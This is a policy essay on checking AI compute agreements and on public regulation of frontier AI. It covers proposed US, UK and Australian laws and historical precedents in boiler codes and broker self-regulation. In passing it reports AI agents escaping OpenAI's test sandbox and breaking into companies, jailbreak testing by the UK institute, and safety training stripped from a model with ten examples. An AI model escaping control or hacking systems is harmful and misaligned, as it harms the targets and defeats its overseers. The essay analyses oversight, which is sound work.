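An inspector who visits a military base to count weapons also learns how the base works. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared that information about his security services would help foreign powers attack him. The biological weapons ban has no inspections, partly because they might have exposed ordinary biotechnology companies' trade secrets. Harack and colleagues call this the trade-off between transparency and security. It would be severe for AI, since the evidence of compliance includes models worth billions of dollars, and governments may not want rivals to know where their armed forces keep their chips. The trade-off need not rule out an agreement, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

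Harack and colleagues propose a way to ease it, using a neutral data centre that both countries build and guard together. For the notice rule, it could work like this:

1. The developer hands over fingerprints of the files from each training run.
2. It later sends the files, encrypted, to the neutral data centre.
3. The computer there confirms that the files match the fingerprints, repeats random parts of the training, and counts the operations.
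4. The only thing that leaves is an agreed result, such as whether the run was above the threshold.

A yes-or-no answer contains one bit of information. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at eight bits each, contains eight trillion, so even thousands of such answers could not reveal much of it. But someone could have tampered with the computer or the program, so both countries would have to examine them in advance. Baker and colleagues describe another version, in which the country doing the checking supplies and runs the computer, while the other country controls the building and everything that leaves it.

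Neither version exists yet. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that countries could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They expected verification of AI in weapons to remain limited. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that verification technology, which July's "Pacing the Frontier" letter asked for, would let both countries pace AI without naively trusting each other.

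### Why the rule would weaken over time

The table above assumes that dangerous models will keep needing 10²⁶ operations. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, then after two years, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take only about 1.1 × 10²⁵. Gomes also cites estimates that chips' cost falls by about 30% a year and that they do about 40% more computing each year for the same energy. After two years, a 10-megawatt site would do about twice as much computing in the same time. Together, the two trends would cut the site's training time from 290 days to about 16.

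The countries could lower the threshold to keep up, but they would have to look for smaller sites, which are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the system would fail first at finding secret sites. A threshold of 10²⁶ already misses most of the Claude models released in 2026. A developer could also stop training just below the threshold and resume a month later, so the rule would have to count all the computing that went into a model.

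Open-weight models weaken the rule differently, because a government can download one instead of training its own. Adapting it takes so little computing that no notice based on the amount of computing would cover it. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of an OpenAI model, which was not open-weight, with ten examples and less than 20 cents' worth of computing.

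Baker and colleagues accept that no such rule can work indefinitely. They think it should be used to monitor the most advanced models, so that governments learn about new dangers and prepare defences before many others can build similar models. This is a reasonable aim, but a government that lets inspectors in gains only a temporary advantage.

### Whether imperfect checks are enough

Sceptics argue that AI cannot be verified because models are easy to copy, a determined government may be able to hide a data centre, and the most informative verification methods are not ready. Harack and colleagues reply that some earlier researchers reached this conclusion without considering methods that protect secrets. They also quote George Shultz, then the US secretary of state, who told senators in 1988, "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification," but said the missile treaty's checks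 were good enough.

The larger the penalty for cheating, the less reliable the checks need to be. In the earlier example, a developer gains 15 by cheating, so a penalty of 20 deters it only if the chance of detection is above 75%. At 50%, the expected penalty is 10 and cheating is still worthwhile. Doubling the penalty to 40 would lower the necessary chance to 37.5%. If inspectors also wrongly accuse an honest country 5% of the time, a penalty of 20 gives honesty an expected penalty of 1, and the chance of catching a cheat has to be above 80%.

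Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. Two independent methods that each have a 40% chance of detecting a violation have a 64% chance between them, and three have a 78% chance, which is just enough for a penalty of 20 to deter cheating. This calculation requires the methods to be independent, and interviews and whistleblowing may not be, because a small, loyal team could defeat both. The checks also have to cover the route the cheat chooses. If the chance of detection is 95% at known data centres and 30% at secret ones, a cheat will use a secret one, and the expected penalty is only 30% of 20, or 6.

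The sceptics are therefore right about some agreements. A government that thought a secret project would give it a lasting advantage would expect to gain far more than 15, and might accept almost any penalty. Late detection is also a problem, because a government caught cheating after training has finished still has the model.

A notice rule is much easier to enforce, because a country that breaks it gains only some secrecy about a project it was free to carry out anyway. If that secrecy is worth 3, a penalty of 20 deters cheating when the chance of detection is above 15%. Chip records, visits to known data centres and ordinary intelligence work might achieve that detection rate without any of the unfinished technology, although nobody has tested them on such an agreement.

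## What public authorities can do that companies cannot

A company cannot inspect a rival's data centre or count chips in another country, so governments would have to carry out most of the checks needed for any agreement between states. Many researchers think governments also need to make developers at home keep their safety promises, well before any such agreement.

Markus Anderljung and colleagues gave an influential early version of this argument in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They considered self-regulation an important first step but not enough, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and models can spread quickly. They wanted public authorities to help set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and enforce the standards, possibly by licensing frontier models. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton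 and colleagues went further in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024). They urged governments to prepare to license the development of exceptionally capable models and to halt it if worrying abilities appeared. They also wanted developers to have to show that their models were safe.

By late 2026, some of the people such rules would bind agreed that self-regulation was not enough. Amodei wrote in a November essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted in thezvi, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, said of the White House accord that "this is no substitute for hard law" (Associated Press, *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said AI's future "must be shaped by elected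 governments serving the public" (Prime Minister's Office).

Their case depends on seven things that governments can do and companies cannot, or cannot do as well:

1. compel a developer to open its models and records
2. bind a developer that would not join voluntarily
3. punish breaches
4. decide on the public's behalf how much risk is acceptable
5. pay for tests that no company would fund alone
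6. handle secret information
7. negotiate with other governments

### Testing by invitation

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart show how much a government can do without the power to compel developers. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports that nine developers agreed, around the time of the Bletchley summit, to let governments test their frontier models before release. Six months later, British MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee were worried by suggestions that some developers had denied the institute access, and they asked the next government to name any that had (*We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

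The institute still learned a good deal from the developers that cooperated. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises two years of tests, up to December 2025. Models' success on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025. The institute's staff also looked for a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. Finding one took minutes with one generation of models and several hours with a later one, roughly 40 times as long, though every system they tested still had some weakness. The institute works with companies to strengthen these safeguards, but developers had their own reasons to do so, and the figures do not show how much the institute contributed.

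In September 2026 the institute lost much of its access. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first, although it had given American bodies access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this had never happened before with an Anthropic model. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with Britain until American officials had tested them.

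Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for a reversal and announced on 12 October that the institute could again test models before release. When a reporter asked how long this would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

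The reversal supports the claim that governments are needed to negotiate with other governments, since no company could have negotiated it on Britain's behalf. But a government had also obstructed the testing in the first place. A British law would have helped only a little, because Parliament could ban the sale of untested models in Britain but could not make an American company defy its own government.

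The American institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has less money and less independence than the British one. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* describes how it lost two directors within months, one of them fired days after his appointment in April, and stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more money.

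A power to compel would stop companies from refusing an institute's requests, but it would not guarantee useful information. Thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with California's law and kept a separate policy that it treats as the real one. Access to the model itself is harder to fake, because an inspector could take a digital fingerprint of the model during the test and check that it matches the model the company later sells. The European Union's AI Office can already demand information and run its own evaluations, but neither the British nor the American institute can.

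### Paying for tests and keeping secrets

Suppose a reliable test for whether a model helps people make biological weapons would cost $12 million to develop and save each of five developers $4 million. Together they would save $20 million, but a developer that paid for the test alone would lose $8 million, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. A government can pay for the test and give it to all of them.

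The companies could also split the cost through a body such as the Frontier Model Forum, at $2.4 million each. The case for public money is therefore strongest for tests that no developer wants, such as one that might delay all their products. The sums are still small. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) gives the same ratio between the two institutes' budgets, which puts the British institute's at roughly $80 million a year, less than a large developer can spend on a single training run.

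Governments also have access to secret information that companies lack. A company that asks its model how to build a nuclear warhead cannot safely judge the answer without help from people cleared to know the correct one. Security agencies may also know which methods an enemy is trying, but they cannot share this with a private auditor.

But secrecy can extend to things that other people need to know. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, a few weeks after rogue agents had broken into several companies. The administration did not publish the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Without the text, other countries cannot adopt the standard and the public cannot judge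 whether the tests are any good. An agency could avoid much of this problem by publishing its procedure and keeping only the dangerous test questions secret.

### Laws, bills and the price of a breach

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report incidents, whether or not they would have done so voluntarily. It also protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. An Illinois law that also takes effect in 2027 uses the same definition of a serious incident.

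These laws are evidence that governments can bind unwilling companies, but much weaker evidence that governments will punish them enough to deter them. For a company with yearly sales of $20 billion, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of sales, whereas the European Union's maximum fine of 3% would be $600 million. If releasing a model a month early is worth $50 million, a $1 million fine does not deter the company even if the state is certain to catch it. A power to stop the release would work much better, because the company could not make the $50 million.

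The United States has no comparable federal law. The Trump administration cancelled an earlier requirement for developers to share safety test results with the government, and in December 2025 Trump signed an order aimed at blocking state regulation of AI. Members of Congress have several competing proposals in front of them:

| Proposal | What developers would have to do | What the government could do |
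|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Submit models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and hand over code, data and weights on request | Test them at the Department of Energy, keep untested models off the market, and fine violators daily |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Test models, publish safety plans, report incidents, and undergo regular reviews by outside evaluators | Ask a federal judge to halt a model that poses a severe, near-term risk |
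| Casar and Sanders's bill | Not build "superintelligent" AI | Enforce a permanent ban |

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill that a Republican and a Democratic senator introduced together in 2025. The bill comes closest to direct public control, and the Energy Department's evaluations under it could be classified.

Anthropic's draft is narrower. It would let the government seek to halt a model only over a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could go to court, and that the bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure,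 outside evaluation and incident reporting. A judge probably could not have stopped OpenAI's July test under these rules, since the agents escaped but the damage was far below $1 billion.

In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Thezvi objected that Anthropic was offering to override state laws in exchange for a weak federal one. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft left out some things the company wants, and that some members of Congress won't pass a law that leaves the states unconstrained. He promised to make it clearer that states would keep an important role.

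### Who decides how much risk to accept

Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $200 million but carry a 1% chance of a disaster costing $50 billion. The expected harm is $500 million, so the release is bad for society. But a company worth $10 billion can lose at most $10 billion, so its expected loss is only $100 million and its expected net gain from the release is $100 million. Even honest managers facing the threat of lawsuits might therefore release the model. This is the best reason for a public authority, rather than the company, to set the limit on risk.

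The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made a similar case in November. Developers had told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but each company applied its own safety threshold and judged whether it had met it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) names ten gaps in Britain's safeguards:

1. There are no definitions of acceptable harm and no risk thresholds.
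2. The state has no legal right of access to models.
3. Nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims.
4. Controls on training, internal use and containment are too weak.
5. Developers do not have to provide evidence of safety before release.
6. They do not have to report incidents.
7. The government cannot restrict or halt a model's deployment.
8. There are too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open-weight models.
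9. The rules on liability and compensation are inadequate.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The July accident involved at least the third, fourth and sixth of these, though it happened at an American company. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, ministers would decide what risks society should accept, the institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could pause risky training, block a release or suspend a service. This separation is useful because the people testing a model would not also have to answer for the economic cost of stopping it.

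The government has not accepted the plan. In April, Narayan said in a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* points out that this approach puts most responsibility on users and leaves regulators unable to test a system or prevent its release. Australia's government has moved further. On 10 November it proposed mandatory independent evaluation and incident reporting for frontier companies operating there, with a new regulator to enforce them, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). A parliamentary committee suggested that developers who train their models abroad could meet the requirements through the network of AI safety institutes.

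Letting ministers decide how much risk is acceptable settles who is entitled to make that decision, but they would still need a numerical limit and a way to measure the risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophe but sets no limit on its probability. If ministers chose one in 10,000 per model per year, no existing test could show whether a model met that limit. They could more realistically require particular safeguards at particular levels of ability, and revise both as the evidence improves.

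### Amodei's November plan

On 30 November Amodei proposed five elements for American legislation, which ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026) summarises:

- **Risk assessments.** Developers would assess the risks every time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly report serious incidents.
- **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for loss of control and threats to national security. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
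- **Embedded evaluators.** Independent evaluators would work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees.
- **A waiting period.** A much more capable model could not help improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an authorised agency could extend the wait.
- **Pacing.** The law would either cap the computing power available for AI research or block models whose abilities had outrun their safeguards. Amodei prefers the second because it rewards companies for improving safety.

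This plan is considerably stronger than Anthropic's draft bill because the government could act before release and without waiting for a near-certain disaster. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to try its own 14-day waiting period. That is only about a sixth to a quarter of the wait it would accept if the law made everyone wait. The gap is roughly what we would expect from the two-developer example, and it is a good argument for a binding rule. But Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted this. Competition therefore does not rule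 out every precaution.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would get the state to write rules in their favour. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, made the same complaint, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He argued that the best-funded laboratories would write rules only they could follow and shut later entrants out of the market.

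This charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Audits and embedded evaluators cost a new company proportionately more, and the export controls that Amodei wants would hold back Chinese rivals. But the 90-day waiting period would mostly hurt the leading company. American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so the wait could erase most of its lead. A company trying only to protect its position would probably not propose that.

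Other critics think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that some AI safety experts said the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances, and that Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that humans cannot control. Thezvi supports most of the plan but doubts that it would constrain developers much, because they already test their models and a reluctant company could write a misleading risk report. He also says that companies have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property.

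### Four ways to divide the work

Public involvement does not have to mean that civil servants write every rule and run every test. The main proposals divide the work differently:

| Model | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct licensing | A public agency | The agency | The agency, by refusing or withdrawing a licence |
| Licensed private regulators | The government sets the goals and private regulators write the details | The private regulators | The private regulators, with the government able to withdraw their licences |
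| Supervised industry body | The industry body, with public approval | The industry body | The industry body, with a public authority able to overrule it |
| Private governance with legal protection | Private bodies that the government authorises | The same bodies | They withdraw certification, and the developer loses its protection from some lawsuits |

Direct licensing gives the public authority the most control. Under such a system, OpenAI might have needed an official's approval before it switched off its models' hacking filters in July. That official would have had to understand the sandbox well enough to see quickly that it was weak. Officials would have to make equally quick judgments about every developer's riskier experiments.

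*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes another arrangement, in which the government would license private regulators and require developers to buy regulatory services from one of them. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of meeting the public goals, and could hire experts at market salaries.

Developers might choose the most lenient regulator, so Hadfield and Clark propose that the government supervise the regulators and withdraw the licence of any that falls short. This should work for common harms, which produce plenty of data, but it works badly for rare disasters. If the government accepts one catastrophe per 1,000 years of a model's use, 20 models in use should cause one about every 50 years. If a regulator's 20 models were ten times too dangerous, they would cause one about every five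 years, so the government might discover the problem only through a catastrophe. It would have to inspect the regulators' methods as well as their results, which requires some of the expertise that private regulators were meant to supply.

An industry body supervised by a public authority would have similar advantages in hiring, and the developers would pay for it. Its members might write rules that suit themselves, but the authority could change those rules. Hassabis and others wanted this kind of body before Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning one with no public supervisor. Public supervision could also bring in Meta and xAI, if the law made membership a condition of doing business.

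In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, an analyst who later worked on AI policy at the White House, proposed using incentives instead of compulsion. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify developers that chose to take part. In return, those developers would gain protection from lawsuits over what customers did with their models. Ball argues that courts otherwise make policy one lawsuit at a time, after the harm, with results that neither developers nor the public can predict. His system would give companies clear standards without giving an agency wide power over them.

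Ball's scheme has two weaknesses as a safety protocol. A developer that does not fear lawsuits can stay out, and it may be the one that most needs checking. The protection from lawsuits would also leave some victims without compensation, a point on which Amodei, who insists on keeping liability, directly disagrees with Ball. The protection is limited, though, and would not have stopped Hugging Face from suing OpenAI, because the attackers were agents in OpenAI's own test and not a customer.

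Most of the recent plans mix these approaches. Amodei would let either agencies or licensed third parties run the tests, and the British committee wants a public regulator that can order independent verification. A mixture makes sense because private experts may be better at writing tests, but stopping a company requires a law, since a developer that refuses to stop can leave a voluntary scheme.

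### The case against public control

The most practical objection is that public agencies may lack expertise. If a good AI researcher costs $500,000 a year, CAISSI's whole budget would pay for 20 of them and leave nothing for computing power. A weak agency can be worse than none, because its approval may falsely reassure people. Britain's institute, created in 2023, became an internationally recognised testing centre within a few years, which shows that a government can build the expertise if it spends the money. But the British committee warned that the institute's work depends on keeping its staff and on companies' cooperation.

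Governments also change course. Trump repealed the previous administration's main executive order on AI on the first day of his second term. Britain's technology secretary promised in November 2024 to legislate within a year, and the bill would have made companies' testing promises binding. Jackson reports, citing anonymous Labour sources, that ministers held it back to please the Trump administration. Two years after the promise there was still no law. bdnews24's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) reports that the White House asked developers to withhold their models from Britain and reversed itself within weeks, and that in the week of the reversal its new AI task force said developers must report security incidents.

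Companies change course too, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. A statute is harder to undo than a company policy or an executive order, and California's law stayed in force after Trump's order against state regulation. The risk of reversal matters more between countries. China has little reason to accept a burdensome limit in exchange for an American promise that the next president could cancel on taking office.

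A third complaint is that politics is too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares it to Treebeard, a creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. But in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) warned that regulators who move fast could write badly designed rules, because researchers still understood the risks poorly. He preferred early, rough commitments that companies would keep revising, and wanted policymakers to encourage them.

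Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has both faults. It sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the energy secretary could change the definition only if Congress approved. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less computing than that, so the bill would not cover them. A better law would write the slow-changing parts into statute, such as the right to inspect a model and the power to stop it, and let an agency update thresholds and tests. That would give officials more discretion, which makes the remaining two objections more serious.

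One risk of public regulation is capture, where regulators come to serve the companies they oversee. The Society for Computers and Law's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024) reports that the committee called this risk "real and growing". Agencies rely on the industry for information and staff, and a small group of rich companies can lobby harder than the scattered public. Regulators need the industry's knowledge, so excluding companies would not solve the problem. Publishing test results and giving outsiders a right to challenge decisions would help. Without a regulator, the same companies would still write the rules, and nobody could overrule them.

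The most serious objection is that governments want AI for their own power. Le Pogam complained that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to shut it down. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and his government has already blocked Anthropic from releasing some models to foreign nationals. An administration that can halt any laboratory could favour its supporters, or demand a powerful model for surveillance while denying it to everyone else.

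Splitting the powers reduces this danger. The requirement in Anthropic's draft to persuade a federal judge would slow down officials who want to stop a model, whether their reasons are good or bad. As a compromise, an agency could be allowed to stop a model for a few weeks but need a judge's approval for anything longer. Independent evaluators could also test the models that governments themselves use. China would have reason to ask for that, because a protocol that bound American companies but exempted the American military would leave out the AI systems China probably fears most.

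## Steam boilers and stockbrokers: private rules given legal force

Several proposals for AI would have private experts write the rules and a public authority enforce them. The United States has long used similar arrangements for steam boilers and stockbrokers. Engineers wrote the boiler rules, and the states turned them into law. Brokers wrote and enforced their own rules under the supervision of a federal agency. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want an organisation for AI modelled on the brokers' one, FINRA, though so far without a federal agency supervising it.

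### Factory boilers before 1905

A steam boiler is a closed metal vessel that turns water into steam under pressure. If the metal tears, the steam and hot water escape almost at once and the boiler explodes. *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, published in Scientific American in March 1881, gives the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company's figures for the United States in 1880: 170 explosions, 259 people killed and 555 injured.

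The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a professional body founded in 1880, counts more than 2,000 boiler explosions in its first decade. By 1890 the United States had some 100,000 boilers, so roughly one in 500 exploded each year. According to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*, many owners raised the pressure to get more work out of their boilers. The typical rating rose from 30 pounds per square inch (psi) in 1850 to 80 psi in 1890.

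Congress had passed boiler laws for steamboats in 1838 and 1852, but no state had a legal code for boilers, according to ASME's *Engineering History*. Insurers did most of the checking. The Hartford company opened in 1866, a year after a boiler explosion destroyed the steamboat Sultana. It had good reason to inspect boilers well because it paid for the damage when an insured one exploded, and Design World credits its inspectors with setting high standards. But owners could avoid inspection by going without insurance, and they could also ignore the boiler-testing code that ASME published soon after its founding.

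### The Brockton explosion and the engineers' code

On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the R.B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people. Accounts of the number injured range from 117 to 150. According to a bulletin published a century later by the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, which works to make boiler inspection uniform, the chief engineer, David Rockwell, used the 1890 boiler sparingly, partly because he did not trust it. That morning he connected it to make extra steam. The plant manager telephoned about a strange humming in the radiators, and an assistant told him that everything was in order. Less than five minutes later the boiler burst at its seams and tore through the four-storey wooden building, which burned down.

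C. E. Roberts, a manager at the Hartford company, said he had learned of no carelessness and blamed a defect that was "impossible to discover", according to J.F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015). His company inspected boilers, so it had a commercial reason to say this, but he may well have been right. Many boilers of the time had lap seams, where overlapping steel plates were riveted together. Cracks can start inside the overlap, out of sight. The hobby magazine Farm Collector explains that they grow slowly over many years, that hammer tests do not find them, and that careful operation does not prevent them. If Roberts was right, better inspections alone could not have solved the problem, and manufacturers also had to build boilers differently.

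Massachusetts set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, and in 1907 the state passed a law on operating and inspecting steam boilers. Manufacturers objected to "needless government interference", and J.F. Ahern credits ASME with helping to overcome their objections. The board's first rules ran to three pages. Ohio passed its own boiler law after three boilers exploded at a tin-plate works in Canton in May 1910, killing at least 15 people.

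A manufacturer that sold boilers in several states now risked having to meet different rules in each. In 1915 ASME published a single 114-page code, which Invention & Technology's *Safety* calls the first comprehensive standard for designing, building, inspecting and testing boilers.

Much of the code concerns things that an inspector can measure. The highest pressure that an owner may use, for example, comes from a short calculation:

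maximum pressure = (strength of the steel × thickness × seam efficiency) / (radius × safety factor)

Seam efficiency is the strength of the seam as a fraction of the strength of the solid plate. Suppose the steel breaks at 55,000 psi, the plate is half an inch thick, the seam is 80% as strong as the plate, the boiler's radius is 30 inches and the safety factor is 5. The maximum allowed pressure is then about 147 psi. If an inspector finds that rust has thinned the plate to 0.4 inches, the maximum drops to about 117 psi. Any competent inspector with the same measurements gets the same answer, so an owner has little room to argue.

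ASME is a private society and could not make anyone follow its code, so states wrote the code into their own laws. Under a bill from the Maine Legislature, for example, a state board writes rules that must conform "as nearly as practicable" to ASME's code and its later amendments. Stricter rules for new boilers take effect only after six months, which gives manufacturers time to adapt.

South Carolina was the last state to pass a boiler law, in May 2005, after 20 bills in 30 years. The National Board blames the delay on opposition from businesses that used boilers and other pressure equipment, and on campaigners who wrote to legislators but never met with those businesses. The campaigners also had few accident statistics, because without a law nobody had to collect them. The bill that passed left out pressure vessels, the closed tanks that the businesses most wanted to keep unregulated. While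 the bill was before the legislature, a boiler explosion killed an operator, Tommy Jarvis, and his family lobbied for the bill.

Under the South Carolina law, new boilers must follow ASME's code or another nationally recognised one. An owner with an unusual design can get a special permit by showing that it is equally safe. Insurance companies can employ the inspectors, but each inspector must pass an examination or hold an equivalent qualification. Private experts write the code and do much of the checking, but the state enforces the rules, so an owner cannot avoid the code or the inspections by dropping an insurer.

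The National Board's job is to make sure that a boiler accepted in one state is acceptable in the others. After a third party inspects a boiler or pressure vessel, the Board issues the manufacturer a number for it and keeps the report on file permanently. By mid-2005 it held more than 38 million registrations.

### How much the code helped

ACHR News' *Boiler Accident Reports* counts 127 people killed by boilers and pressure vessels in the ten years from 1992, or just under 13 a year. The insurer counted 259 deaths in 1880. The American population grew more than fivefold in between, so the risk per person fell about a hundredfold.

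The code was not the only reason deaths fell. The comparison starts 35 years before ASME published it, and designers were already making safer boilers before the code came out. George Babcock, a boiler designer, belonged to a generation of inventors who responded to disasters such as the one in Hague Street, Manhattan, which killed more than 60 people, according to ASME's *George Herman Babcock*. Factories also replaced many of their steam engines with electric motors, so fewer people worked near a boiler. The two death counts come from different organisations, and either may be incomplete.

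The effect of the steamboat laws is easier to judge, because historians have figures for both explosions and traffic. Explosions per million person-miles averaged about 0.044 in the late 1820s, 0.008 in the five years to 1852, and 0.002 in the five years after that. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a statistical study of these figures, concludes that the 1852 law sharply reduced explosions but the 1838 law did not, and that boilers had been getting safer from the beginning. It suggests that the federal government may have done more good by researching boiler technology and publishing the results than by regulating.

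That finding fits the history of ASME's code, which engineers could write because they already agreed on most of what makes a boiler burst. They had decades of explosions to learn from and could calculate a safe pressure in advance. Frontier AI has no equivalent calculation. If a state wrote today's AI evaluations into law, as Maine did with the boiler code, it would give legal force to tests whose results experts still dispute, as METR and Anthropic did this autumn.

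### The stockbrokers' first code

The problem among stockbrokers was enforcement rather than physics. Most of them agreed on what counted as cheating a customer, but they could not stop the few who did it. The trouble was worst in the over-the-counter market, where firms traded securities directly instead of on an exchange such as the New York Stock Exchange. In 1912 investment houses formed a trade group to improve standards in the business, but according to the SEC Historical Society, it had no power to enforce them and many members preferred it that way.

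Antitrust law also stood in the way. An industry memorandum, *Self-Regulation and the Maloney Bill* (1938), called it the "principal obstacle" to effective self-regulation, because almost any rule that competitors agree on restrains trade. During the Great Depression, the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 temporarily removed this obstacle by letting industries write codes of conduct under government supervision, exempt from antitrust law. According to the SEC Historical Society's *The FINRA Donation*, some 2,200 over-the-counter firms approved a code and only 44 objected. By August 1934 the code had 2,754 members. Its officials developed examinations for salesmen and policed dealers by region. They also stopped dealers from undercutting one another with discounts, which protected the dealers more than their customers.

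In May 1935, after the brokers' code had run for about eighteen months, the Supreme Court struck down the 1933 Act. The industry asked its lawyers whether it could continue the code voluntarily. They thought the industry would probably win an antitrust case, but only after long and expensive litigation, and advised firms not to sign a voluntary code. The brokers kept a weaker organisation going, without enforcement powers. It soon had 1,671 members, about 40% fewer than under the code.

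### Supervision by the SEC

In 1937 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets, began drafting a law to let the industry police itself. It wanted this partly because, as one SEC official admitted, the commission lacked detailed information about trading practices in the over-the-counter market. That gave the industry considerable leverage, and the two sides bargained over the bill for months.

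Congress passed the Maloney Act in June 1938. It let brokers form an association that could write rules and fine, suspend or expel members who broke them. The association could not fix prices, and the law gave the SEC strong powers over it. U.S. Congress' *Maloney Act* (1938) allowed the commission to:

- block any change to the association's rules, or strike down an existing rule
- rewrite the rules on discipline, membership and the choice of officers
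- review any penalty or refusal of membership, and cancel or reduce excessive penalties
- suspend the association or revoke its registration if it failed to enforce its own rules
- remove officers who deliberately failed to enforce them

Joining the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) was voluntary, but members could refuse to give outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another. Small firms feared that large firms in the East would run the association, so William O. Douglas, the SEC's chairman, told its founders to organise "from the bottom up rather than the top down". The NASD registered in August 1939 and had 2,616 member firms by the end of the year.

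Senator Francis Maloney, who sponsored the law, told brokers that month in *Regulation of the Over-the-Counter Security Markets* (1939) that the industry should prevent corruption from within and leave the SEC a "residual" role. Douglas compared that role to a loaded shotgun that the government kept behind the door and hoped never to use.

### Protection from antitrust law

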